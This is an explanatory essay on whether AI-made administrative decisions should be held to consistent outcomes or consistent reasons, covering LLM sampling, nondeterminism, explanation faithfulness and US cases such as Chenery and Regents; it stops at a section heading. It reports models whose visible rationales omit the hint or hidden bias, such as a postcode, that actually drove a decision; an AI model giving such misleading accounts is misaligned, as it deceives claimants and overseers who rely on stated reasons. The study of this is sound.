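# Should AI Decisions Be Held to Consistency of Outcomes or Consistency of Reasons?

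## What do consistent outcomes and consistent reasons mean?

Agencies, banks and employers use AI systems to decide applications, or to recommend decisions to the staff who sign them. An overseer is anyone with authority to check those decisions, such as a court, regulator, auditor or supervising official. Overseers can look for two kinds of consistency. Outcome consistency means that like cases receive like decisions, and the same case receives the same decision when the system runs it again. Reason consistency means that the grounds and standards stated for decisions do not contradict one another across runs, cases or time. A ground is a fact or rule cited to justify a decision.

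An invented case shows how decisions can have one kind of consistency without the other. A housing-aid agency grants a claim only if the claimant's income is within a limit and the claimant has proved residence in the district. A language model reads each file and returns a decision and a stated rationale, a short explanation sent with the decision. To check the model, an official runs one file ten times, and the model refuses the claim every time. Verdict stability, the share of repeated runs that give the same decision on the same input, is 100 percent. At least three different patterns could lie behind those refusals.

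Rationales for the same decision can differ because each cites only some of the grounds, which is called partial citation. For example, a claimant might earn too much and also have sent no proof of residence, either of which is enough to reject the claim. If five rationales mention only the income and five mention only the missing proof, all ten can be true, and none contradicts another.

The findings can also contradict each other. In five rationales, income is over the limit and the proof of residence is acceptable, while in the other five, income is within the limit and the proof is unacceptable. Each refusal follows from its own findings, but the findings cannot all be true of one file. The refusal could also be wrong even though all ten runs agree on it. If the first five runs misread the payslips and the other five misread the lease, the claimant meets both conditions and is entitled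 to aid.

In the remaining pattern, the cause of the decision is hidden. All ten runs end in refusal, with an identically worded rationale that income is over the limit. The payslips are irregular, and a careful official could read them either way, but the claimant's postcode tipped the model toward refusal. With the same payslips and an address a few streets away, still inside the district, all ten runs would have ended in a grant.

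### The same file, similar files, later files

The simplest test of consistency is to rerun one file, because nothing about the case changes. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an essay on legal precedent, points out that courts rarely face a question identical to one they have already answered. Software makes exact repetition easy, but ten matching refusals are evidence about one file, and how much they reveal about the system depends on how close the call was. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an automated grader made five passes over the same answers. Its verdict changed only on items where its average probability of "requirement met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. An official who reruns only easy files may see no variation and learn little about the hard ones.

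To check whether similar files get the same outcome, an overseer needs to know what counts as similar. Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, calls two cases alike if and only if their fact patterns are the same, however much the particulars differ. For example, two claimants with the same payslips might describe their housing differently, one writing "I lodge with my aunt" and the other "I rent a room from a relative". If the residence rule treats these arrangements the same way, the model should too. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the commercial version of the problem. Two people preparing for the same job interview may receive different lists of topics because they worded the same question slightly differently, and a bank whose disclosures vary with the customer's phrasing risks breaking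 its compliance rules. Someone has to decide which facts matter before an overseer can call two files alike, so even comparing outcomes depends on a judgment about reasons.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may install a new version of a model under an unchanged name. The same file could therefore fail in March and succeed in April even though the agency changed nothing. Perry's main example of inconsistency comes from compensation for wrongful imprisonment. An English assessor cut Jim Robinson's award by 10 percent because of his long criminal record. A different assessor later cut Vincent Hickey's by 25 percent, although Hickey's record was no worse. The courts let both figures stand because each was reasonable taken alone. Perry observes that many philosophers think it irrational to hold contradictory beliefs at the same time, whereas a person who believes one thing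 on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday may have reconsidered. Perry still argues that the later official should follow the earlier decision unless the later official is more likely to be right. By analogy, contradictory findings from one version of a model in one afternoon look worse than a change after an update, which might be a correction.

### How a model produces a decision and its reasons

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the rule, the file and whatever text it has already produced, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. If *z* with subscript *i* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting named temperature, the probability of that token is

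$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Their toy example is a customer-support system with four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, those scores become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45 percent. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At a temperature of 1, more than a third of the draws select a step other than looking up the order.

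Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. In this step-by-step text, a model might list the payslips, add them up and compare the total with the limit. The answer then gives the decision and the stated rationale. The claimant normally sees the rationale but not the trace, and the two can differ considerably. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that in 55 percent of cases where models followed a misleading hint, the trace contained words referring to the hint and the visible answer did not. An agency could also have a second program write the explanation after the decision is made. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that such a program can produce convincing text with no guarantee that it reflects how the decision was made. When the explanation is written also matters legally, because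 administrative law bars agencies from defending a decision on grounds they did not give when they acted.

The model generates the trace by the same random sampling as the rest of its output, so one early difference can affect everything that follows. If the trace opens with the payslips, the model may reach "income too high" and stop, whereas if it opens with the lease, the model may stop at the missing proof. That alone could produce partial citation, with no disagreement about the file. A different draw in the middle of a sum could change the total, and then the findings themselves would differ. Hydari and Iqbal therefore distinguish variation in wording, which may leave two responses equivalent for the task, from variation that changes an action such as a refund.

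An operator can turn off the random drawing of tokens by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time. In practice, outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

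The variation arises because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Small discrepancies can grow larger over long traces. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changed only the hardware and batch size for one reasoning model and saw response lengths differ by up to 9,000 tokens.

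None of this engineering helps when the input changes by a word. A perfectly repeatable model that refuses the aunt's lodger every time may still grant the relative's tenant every time. The wording of the rule matters too. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of customer-support dialogues. Models from different providers agreed less when the rule was in Korean than when in English, and variation between repeated runs accounted for only part of the disagreement. An agency that translates its eligibility rule may therefore change who gets aid.

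### Four meanings of "the same reasons"

An official who reports that ten runs gave "the same reasons" might mean that they used the same wording, which is the easiest thing to check but the least informative. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the traces that models wrote for the same problems in seven languages. They caution that some differences between traces are ordinary variation in language, while others are differences in supporting evidence. Identical wording is also unreliable, because ten identical rationales can all omit the real cause of the decisions.

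The official might instead mean that the grounds should be the same, whatever the phrasing. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured something close to this with models that audited human-resources software, on tasks such as checking whether a text kept to a word limit. Two runs that both pass the text, one after counting 155 words and the other after counting 156, agree in verdict but differ in reasoning. Shergadwala defines reasoning stability as the size of the largest group of equivalent justifications divided by the number of runs. Applied to the grounds in the housing-aid case, this gives 50 percent for partial citation, 50 percent for contradictory findings and 100 percent for the hidden cause. The harmless split and the damaging one therefore get the same score, and the misleading rationale gets the highest. Reason consistency requires only that grounds not contradict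 one another, so contradictory findings fail, while partial citation and the hidden cause both pass.

A third meaning is applying the same standard, which can be checked only by comparing files. Suppose the model averages one claimant's income over three months and uses only the latest month for another. The same ground, "income over the limit", appears in both rationales, but the agency has measured the two people's incomes differently. If it had announced the three-month average as its policy, it would also have broken what Perry calls a commitment. Perry treats consistency with a commitment separately from consistency between two decisions.

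Finally, "the same reasons" can mean that the reasons given in a trace or rationale are the ones that actually produced the decision. This is called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes and will be wrong about some inputs.

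Faithfulness is a separate property from reason consistency, not a stricter form of it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine the computation that produced them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the proxies researchers use rest on different assumptions.

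Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that similar inputs and similar decisions imply similar reasoning. Under that assumption, if the explanations differ, at least one must misdescribe the reasoning. The assumption suits a fixed classifier better than a model that samples its reasoning trace. One run may have stopped at the payslips and another at the lease, in which case each rationale could be faithful to its own run.

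### Why outcomes alone may seem enough

An overseer has to decide whether consistent outcomes are enough or whether reasons must be consistent too, and in which of these senses. The case for requiring only consistent outcomes starts from what the claimant has at stake, which is being able to pay the rent. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, defines noise as unwanted variability in judgment, and gives the example of a disability-benefits system in which different judges decide the same cases differently, so that claimants face a lottery. Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, notes the common claim that justice requires similar treatment for people in similar situations. Both points concern the decisions people receive rather than the explanations for them. If every run of a file ends in the same refusal, claimants no longer face a lottery, and partial citation shows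 that a decision can be sound even when the reasons given for it shift.

Outcomes are also easier to compare than reasons. It is clear whether two requests were both refused, but comparing the rationales requires judging what counts as the same ground. An AI can also easily meet a demand for consistent reasons by repeating a stock paragraph, and a decision with a hidden cause looks more or less the same from the outside.

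Outcome consistency appeals partly because of an older picture of automation. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argued that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment, and in the 2023 interview he said that they "give the same answer every time". That is true of a fixed statistical formula but not of a language model that samples its text, so an overseer has to test such a model for outcome consistency rather than presume it. Sunstein also allows that an algorithm free of noise may be biased or make big mistakes, and a preference for certain postcodes would be one such bias.

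Contradictory findings pose a more practical problem for the outcomes-only view. The agency sends the claimant one letter, based on one run, and a different run could have given different reasons. The claimant may therefore bring better payslips or a better lease to the appeal, depending on which run produced the letter.

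## What does administrative law require of outcomes and reasons?

A claimant who appeals a refusal has to challenge the reasons in the refusal letter. In the United States, those reasons also bind a federal agency, because a court reviewing its decision normally considers only the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Judges developed this rule for human officials in the 1940s, and they apply it alongside duties to treat like cases alike and to explain changes of position.

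The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court. Judges must set aside an action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a standard whose history Bolinder (2026) traces to the 1920s. In practice, judges mostly examine the agency's reasoning, although the words suggest a test for absurd results. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment, but may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented on other points in that case, wrote that the action must be reasonable and reasonably explained.

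An agency can therefore lose even when the law permits the outcome it chose. All sides in *Regents* agreed that the department could end the immigration program at issue, but the department still lost. In such cases, the court usually vacates (cancels) the decision and remands the matter (sends it back) to the agency. The agency may then make the same decision again if it gives adequate reasons.

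### One result on two sets of grounds

The rule against new grounds takes its name from a dispute over shares. Under a 1935 statute, Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. Between November 1937 and June 1940, while the SEC was considering a series of plans, Federal's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares on the open market. The last plan would have converted preferred shares into common stock of a new company, giving the managers more than 10 percent of that stock. Justice Black noted that they had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million.

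Although the SEC found no fraud or concealment, in September 1941 it approved a plan under which the managers had to surrender their shares at cost plus 4 percent interest, while other holders' shares converted. The SEC said it was only applying principles courts had already established, under which managers, like trustees, may not trade in property they oversee for others. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court read those precedents and found that they did not forbid officers to buy their company's stock merely because they were officers.

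The SEC's lawyers also argued that managers control the timing and course of a reorganization, and that the SEC knew from long experience what dangers this created. The Supreme Court agreed that the SEC had power to act against such dangers, but the SEC had not relied on them in 1941, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis.

Justice Frankfurter explained in his opinion why courts treat agencies more strictly than trial judges. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeals court affirms, because sending the case back would be a waste. But if a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals court cannot find it instead. Frankfurter treated agencies like juries in this respect. Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was "fair and equitable" to investors, and a court that made that judgment itself would be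 taking over the SEC's job.

When the case returned to the SEC, the company asked to give the managers the same stock as everyone else. The SEC refused in February 1945, this time relying on the 1935 statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers who buy shares while drafting a reorganization plan are tempted to encourage the public to sell cheaply. Such managers can influence the price through dividends and accounts, and may learn early what the SEC thinks of the plan. The SEC did not require evidence of bad faith, because it would be practically impossible to prove that no investor had suffered.

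An appeals court thought the 1943 ruling prohibited this. In 1947 the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the SEC, in a decision known as *Chenery II*. Justice Murphy explained that the earlier ruling had rejected only the SEC's original reasons and left the agency free to "deal with the problem afresh". He added, as a corollary, that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at it.

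The managers thus met the same outcome twice, on different grounds. The 1945 order was upheld despite its new grounds, although the 1941 order had been set aside with the same outcome. In the housing-aid case, suppose that the agency's letter refuses a claim only because income is over the limit, and a court finds the income figure wrong. Under *Chenery*, the agency's lawyer cannot defend the refusal by pointing to a weak proof of residence, but the agency can reconsider the claim, assess the proof and refuse again for that reason.

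Justice Jackson thought that this made judicial review "a hopeless formality", and Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined the dissent. Jackson pointed out that the order, the evidence and the statute were all unchanged, and that the majority was deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced before. His main complaint was that no rule had prohibited the purchases when the managers made them, and that the SEC still declined to announce one. This shows a limit of the *Chenery* rule, which forces an agency to state its own ground but doesn't force it to apply that ground to the next company. The SEC expressly left itself room to treat later cases differently, noting that special treatment might be inappropriate for incidental purchases.

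### Like cases, or a relevant difference

*Chenery* concerns the reasons for a single decision. A separate duty applies when an agency treats two parties differently. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a case in *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), which involved two utilities that had made almost the same mistake. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) charges utilities an annual fee based on the electricity they transmit between states. A utility that reported too much for 2001 had until the end of 2002 to correct the figure. Kansas City Power and Light, which FERC was auditing, sent its correction in March 2003, and FERC accepted it. After learning of this, Westar checked its own reports, found similar errors and filed a correction in December 2003. FERC rejected Westar's correction for 2001 as too late.

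Three of FERC's four reasons were that the regulation set a clear deadline, that late corrections would mean recalculating everyone's bills, and that nothing FERC had said about audits overrode the deadline. The D.C. Circuit observed that these reasons applied equally to Kansas City, so they could justify refusing both companies but not refusing only one. FERC's fourth reason was that its own auditors had delayed Kansas City's filing. That would have distinguished the two companies, but the record contained no evidence of such a delay and suggested instead that Kansas City had discovered its error through the audit.

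At oral argument, FERC's lawyer argued for the first time that Kansas City had filed before the agency sent out its bills, while Westar had filed afterward. The judges said that this argument came too late and that it undercut FERC's claim to care so much about the year-end deadline. The *Chenery* rule thus limited how FERC could defend its unequal treatment. The court returned the matter to FERC without granting Westar the right to file late, and FERC could still treat the two companies differently if it found a meaningful distinction.

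A more difficult case is the D.C. Circuit's *American Whitewater v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (July 2026). A group representing kayakers and canoeists applied to join a proceeding about an old dam on Missouri's Niangua River. It applied almost nine months after the deadline, explaining that it had only recently learned of the proceeding. Under its rule, FERC "may consider" five factors when someone applies late, including the excuse for lateness, possible disruption and whether anyone else represents the applicant's interest. FERC found the excuse inadequate and did not consider the other factors.

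All three judges agreed that the rule allowed FERC to decide based on the excuse alone. Two of them still vacated the refusal, because FERC had admitted other latecomers without requiring a good excuse. In three decisions from 2021 and 2023, it had not considered the excuse, and in a 2018 decision it had weighed other factors even though the excuse was an administrative oversight. Judge Rogers wrote that the inconsistency was "not in outcomes, but in the legal rules" FERC had adopted and applied.

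Judge Pan, dissenting, thought the cases were different. The latecomers in those four decisions were between a few and 18 days late, and one had been dealing with the effects of Hurricane Harvey. American Whitewater was nine months late, though it was an experienced participant and FERC had twice published notice of the proceeding. The majority answered that FERC had not given the length of the delay as its reason for refusal. The majority also cited a 2023 decision in which FERC had admitted parties more than 14 and 19 months late. Pan replied that the applicant in that case had described itself as a small volunteer organization with no lawyers.

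The judges disagreed about which facts make two applications alike. The majority relied on FERC's announced standard, which requires an applicant to first excuse its lateness, whether the delay is two weeks or nine months. If FERC had adopted a policy of forgiving short delays, many of the same decisions would look consistent. The majority said that such a policy might be sensible, but that FERC had not shown it had one. Pan has a point that FERC's order did mention the nine-month delay and the group's experience. Even so, the ruling is a clear example of a court that could accept different outcomes but not an unexplained difference in the standard behind them.

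### When an agency changes its mind

An agency that had to treat every new case like the old ones could never correct a bad policy. The leading decision on this problem is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years, the Federal Communications Commission had not penalized broadcasters for an isolated expletive. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, and later applied the new policy to two awards shows on Fox. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the change was not arbitrary or capricious.

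Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, and it cannot ignore rules that are still in force. It must also have good reasons for the new policy, but need not convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. This standard is easier to meet than Perry's presumption in favor of the earlier decision. *Fox* requires a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have made serious plans based on the old policy.

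Administrative law lets an agency change its reasons over time, provided that it acknowledges and explains the change. For example, an agency may hold in March that an expletive is harmless and in April that the same expletive is indecent.

The 2020 *Regents* case tested both this duty and the *Chenery* rule. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let certain people brought to the country as children apply for a renewable two-year reprieve from deportation. Participants could also get work permits and became eligible for some public benefits. About 700,000 people had taken part. In September 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the department that the program was unlawful. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended it the next day in a memorandum, giving illegality as her only reason.

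Several groups sued, and a judge in Washington found the explanation too thin but gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum that left Duke's decision in place and gave three reasons for it, each of which she described as sufficient by itself. She wrote that the program was illegal, that even if it was legal, serious doubts about its legality justified ending it, and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as a preference for leaving relief for a whole class of people to Congress.

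Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, said that the judge's order had let the department either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision. A new decision could rest on new reasons, but the department would have to follow the procedures for new action. Nielsen chose the first option. Her policy reasons and her doubts about legality did not appear in Duke's memorandum, so the Court disregarded them as post hoc rationalizations, meaning justifications offered after the decision was made.

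The Supreme Court then found the reasons in Duke's memorandum inadequate. The Attorney General's advice relied on an appeals court ruling against a related program, but that ruling had objected to the benefits, not to the promise not to deport. Duke could have ended the benefits and kept the promise, but gave no sign of having considered this. The Court compared her decision with the one in its 1983 *State Farm* case, where a safety agency had scrapped a rule that let carmakers choose between automatic seatbelts and airbags. The agency had decided that the seatbelts would not work well, but had not considered requiring airbags. Duke had also ignored people who had enrolled in degree programs, bought homes or started businesses in reliance on DACA. The department could have decided that their reliance deserved little weight, but it had to consider it.

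Justice Kavanaugh would have accepted Nielsen's memorandum. He read the precedents as barring post hoc explanations invented by lawyers or judges, and Nielsen was the official in charge. Because this was a general policy with continuing effects, he thought the court should ask whether the latest official explanation was reasonable. Courts might have reason to be stricter when an agency decides an individual's case, because they are reviewing what happened in that proceeding. He also found it strange to exclude a Cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the matter back to the same department for an explanation.

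Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and rejected the distinction between policies and individual cases. When an agency gives its reasons with its decision, the public can respond to them in time, people can be more confident that the agency is not merely saying what will win in court, and challengers do not have to contest reasons that keep changing. By the time Nielsen wrote, three courts had already found flaws in Duke's explanation. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, called the Court's reasons for refusing the later justifications sound, but he was not neutral, having co-written a brief for one group of challengers.

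Kavanaugh is right that much depended on form. If Nielsen had issued a new decision to end the program, the same reasons could have counted. But she would then have had to take responsibility for the result, which she could leave with Duke by only adding arguments for the earlier decision. The majority also accepted Duke's stated reason without asking whether it was a pretext that concealed the real one.

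### Who has to do the reasoning?

The 1943 opinion said little about why an agency must do its own reasoning beyond the comparison with a jury. Kevin Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) bases the rule on the limits on delegation. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can let an agency make policy only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Stack argues that an agency's duty to state its grounds is part of this arrangement. Congress has authorized the agency to act on a judgment about the statute's aims. The stated grounds let a court check that the agency made such a judgment, whereas a good argument from a lawyer shows only that it could have.

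The delegation argument fits *Chenery* well. Congress asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, but in 1941 the SEC merely copied what it took to be the courts' answer. The argument also explains why FERC's lawyer could not save the Westar order. It explains *Regents* less well, because Nielsen held the power that Congress had delegated. If the aim is only to ensure that the right official exercises judgment, her memorandum should have counted. The majority needed Roberts's arguments about timing to exclude it, and those concern fairness to the public and to litigants more than the division of power between courts and agencies.

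Critics have argued from the start that the rule creates needless work. Justice Black, dissenting from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision, thought that the SEC's reasons were already clear and that the majority was asking it "to use more words". He warned that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in minutiae. The law review article *Chenery Unmasked* later argued that the rule forces wasteful remands. The share dispute supports the critics, since the managers faced the same result in 1947 as in 1941. In *Regents*, Kavanaugh similarly predicted that the department could relabel Nielsen's memorandum and perhaps elaborate on it, so the only practical effect would be delay.

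One reply is that the SEC changed the substance of its reasoning. In 1941 it relied on court precedents about trustees, and the managers could answer by showing that the precedents did not apply. In 1945 it relied on the conflict of interest that arises when managers trade during a reorganization, and the managers had to answer that differently. The result of a remand is also not always predictable. After *Regents*, the department restricted DACA while it reconsidered the program, but did not end it before the administration left office in January 2021.

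That last example also supports an argument against the rule. Justice Alito protested that courts had never held that the government lacked the power to end the program, yet had blocked it from doing so for an entire presidential term. Delay can decide the outcome when the officials who want a policy are about to leave office. An agency can avoid much of this delay by considering the alternatives and writing down all its reasons before it acts, but that does not help officials who discover a better reason later.

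### Errors that make no difference

Courts do not have to send an agency's decision back for every mistake. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to take account of "prejudicial error", which means that they should overlook errors that did no harm. Harm is easy to judge when an agency misprints a date, but harder when the error is in the reasoning, because a court that predicts what the agency would have decided without the error comes close to making the decision itself.

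The Supreme Court addressed this tension in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell their products. The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping the products away from young people would be critical to its assessment. It then refused the applications without considering the details of those plans, saying it had seen similar measures before and knew they did not solve the problem. An appeals court found that the FDA had changed its requirements unfairly and rejected the agency's argument that ignoring the plans was harmless.

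In *White Lion*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FDA on most of the alleged changes of position. On the marketing plans, it sent the case back to the appeals court, which had relied too heavily on *Calcutt v. FDIC*, a 2023 decision that mentioned an exception to remand where the law required the agency to take the same action anyway. The Court recognized that the exceptions could be wider. A remand may be pointless if there is no doubt what the agency will do, or unnecessary if only one of the many findings supporting a decision is unsound. The justices did not set out a complete test or decide whether the FDA's error was harmless.

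Suppose again that the letter refusing housing aid relies on a mistaken income figure. If the claimant never sent any proof of residence, a court might find the error harmless, because the agency would have to refuse anyway and a remand would achieve nothing for this claim. If the claimant sent an unusual lease that an official has to interpret, the court cannot be sure of the result, and finding the error harmless would mean interpreting the lease for the agency.

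Agencies can also forfeit the argument that an error was harmless. In *American Whitewater*, the D.C. Circuit noted that FERC had not made that argument or claimed that it would refuse the group again under the other factors. Nobody had opposed the application, and FERC had identified no disruption that admitting the group would cause, so there was little basis for predicting another refusal.

### Does *Chenery* apply to questions of pure law?

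The delegation argument suggests another possible exception to the *Chenery* rule, most obviously for questions about what a statute means. If an agency must do its own reasoning because Congress gave it a judgment to make, the rule may have less purpose where Congress gave it none. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. After that decision, an agency's legal argument looks more like a trial judge's, which the rule does not cover.

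The issue came up in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* in July 2026. Environmental groups had challenged a rule about when owners can modify factories and other stationary sources of air pollution without a Clean Air Act permit. The court denied the challenges because the groups had not shown that the rule was unlawful or arbitrary, according to the opinion published on FindLaw. In a commentary on the case, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, says Judge Henderson's opinion suggests that *Chenery* may no longer apply to "pure statutory interpretation questions". By that account, the court raised the possibility of a new exception but did not establish one.

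Others want to keep the rule in such cases. In *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Supreme Court to review a ruling on the federal standard for fine soot. The Chamber argues that the D.C. Circuit violated *Chenery* by relying on its own theory of the agency's statutory authority. Either businesses or environmental groups can benefit from holding an agency to its stated reading of a statute, depending on who is challenging the regulation.

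An exception for pure questions of law would not have helped the SEC in 1943, because its legal ground was wrong and the alternative its lawyers offered required a judgment about fairness that Congress had left to the SEC. *Regents* is harder to classify because the justices disagreed about whether the law left the agency any choice. The majority thought that even if the benefits were illegal, Duke still had to decide whether to keep the promise not to deport. Justice Thomas, joined by Alito and Gorsuch, considered the whole program unlawful, which left the department nothing to weigh. A court would have to settle that kind of disagreement before it could apply the exception.

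## Must a stated reason be the real cause of the decision?

The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to the reason it gave, whether or not that reason motivated the official who signed the decision. Suppose a caseworker at the housing-aid agency dislikes a claimant, searches the file for a way to refuse, and finds that the claimant's income really is over the limit. The refusal letter cites income. That is at best an incomplete account of what caused the refusal, but it may still be a good commitment, because the eligibility rule supports it, the payslips confirm it, and the agency is ready to refuse everyone else with the same income.

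A reason can be a cause, which is whatever produced the decision, or a commitment, which is a justification the decision-maker publicly adopts and must stand by. Faithfulness concerns causes, and reason consistency concerns commitments. The law mostly enforces commitments and examines causes only when something has gone badly wrong.

### Courts seldom ask what an official was thinking

In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set the rates that livestock market agencies could charge. The agencies sued, and a trial court let them question the Secretary, in a deposition and at trial, about how closely he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this questioning was improper. It reasoned that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence, and that a judge could not be questioned that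 way either. The Secretary had also written to a newspaper to criticize an earlier ruling against him, but the Court did not think that strong views disqualified him.

Sometimes no single train of thought lies behind a decision. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, discuss courts on which "reasons and outcomes pull apart". Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both. A second finds a contract but no breach, and a third finds a breach but no contract. Two of the three judges accept each element, but only one would find the defendant liable, so the result depends on whether the court votes on the elements or on the outcome. If it votes on the elements, it will hold the defendant liable based on a pair of findings that only one judge accepts. The court can adopt those findings as its reasons, but they do not describe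 how a majority of its members reasoned.

Even a judge sitting alone may not reason in the order the opinion suggests. The Legal Realists, mainly American scholars of the early twentieth century, argued that judges tend to sense the right outcome first and then look for law to support it. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes their view of precedent as a large stock of old cases in which a judge can usually find one that fits. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) says the conventional wisdom is almost certainly that opinions make discretionary choices look compelled. He concludes that people exaggerate the importance of candor in judges.

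That conclusion depends on what candor demands. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which judges must not state what they believe to be false or misleading, from a broader one that calls for them to be searchingly open about hard questions. A judge who started from a hunch can still be candid in the narrow sense if she believes that the precedents she cites are sound and support the result. Requiring her to be sincere is weaker than requiring her to state the real cause of her decision, because people can be sincerely wrong about why they did something.

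### The citizenship question

The leading case on insincere reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. His one stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act.

After opponents sued, the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed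 interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and their letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce. The lawyers then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting their stated need.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two majorities. He and the four more conservative justices held that the stated reason, taken at face value, was good enough. Adding the citizenship question would reduce the number of people whose citizenship the Census Bureau had to estimate from about 35 million to 13.8 million. The Bureau preferred to rely on existing government records, but this majority held that the choice belonged to Ross. Roberts then joined the four liberal justices in holding that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", and they sent the matter back to the agency. The question never appeared on the 2020 census.

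Roberts presented this as a narrow exception. Courts may look into an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", a test from a 1971 decision. They may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, since politics and public relations routinely influence policy. Roberts saw nothing wrong with an official taking office with a preferred policy and asking staff lawyers to support it. Ross never gave a deposition, even in this case.

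Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had additional motives, and he feared endless disputes over documents and testimony. Justice Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that courts had any authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) endorses the similar view that courts should judge officials' actions by legal standards without examining their motives.

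Thomas's practical worry is partly justified, because the majority needed an unusually full record to reach its finding, and a more careful agency would have left less evidence. But the alternative would have let Ross rely on a reason his staff had found for him after he had made up his mind.

### Why a false reason can sink a lawful decision

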